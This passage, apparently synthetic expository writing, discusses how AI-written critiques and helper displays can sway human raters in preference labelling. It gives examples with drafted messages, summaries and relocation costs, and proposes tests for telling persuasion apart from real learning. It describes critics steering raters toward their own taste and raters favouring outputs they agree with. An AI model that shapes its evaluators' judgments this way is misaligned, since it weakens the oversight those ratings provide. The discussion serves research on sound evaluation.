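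A more accurate error model would therefore add a term, c, for the helper's influence, making the log-odds v(A) − v(B) + b + c. A reference label can show whether the fall in b outweighs the added c. Without their labels, Jain and colleagues would have seen only that the display changed the ratings, and they might have preferred the full report because raters who saw it agreed with the AI more.

Questions of value usually have no such label. Suppose a user asks for help writing to a friend who has missed three deadlines. At first, 60% of raters prefer the gentler of two drafts. After reading a critique that calls this draft evasive, 65% prefer the blunter one. The gap has moved by about 1, as it did when raters of the flattering answer received sources. The critique may have pointed out something the raters cared about but had overlooked, or the critic may favor bluntness and have persuaded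 them to prefer it. The ratings would be the same in both cases, and fact-checking can't settle which draft was better.

Saunders and colleagues' results show a mild version of this problem. Critiques lowered the average rating of AI-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9, and the planted flaws suggest that raters had been missing real faults. But how many points a summary should lose for leaving out a minor detail is partly a matter of taste, and no reference label shows that 4.9 is closer to the right rating.

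Jain and colleagues acknowledge that moral questions may lack a good source of reference labels. Breaking a judgment into smaller parts doesn't necessarily provide one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that such methods assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, while in difficult research even experts disagree about some parts. Breaking up a judgment still helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

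A developer can test whether critiques are swaying raters without knowing the correct label. One test is to show different raters critiques from opposite sides. If each group adopts the view of whichever critique it read, the critiques are determining the ratings, rather than the raters' own values. Another test is to ask the same raters again a month later, without the critique. If they return to the choice they made before reading it, they were probably never convinced. However, this second test can't distinguish raters who learned something from raters who permanently adopted the critic's taste, since both would keep their new choice.

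The safest way to help raters with such questions is probably to give them material and let them draw the conclusion, which worked for Jain and colleagues. In the earlier case of the job in another city, one critique could be that the moving quotes total $8,000, although the AI's answer accepted the user's figure of $500. A rater can check that by adding up the quotes. Another critique could be that the answer gives too much weight to living near one's parents. A rater can't check that the same way, and one who accepts it has replaced the user's priorities with the critic's.
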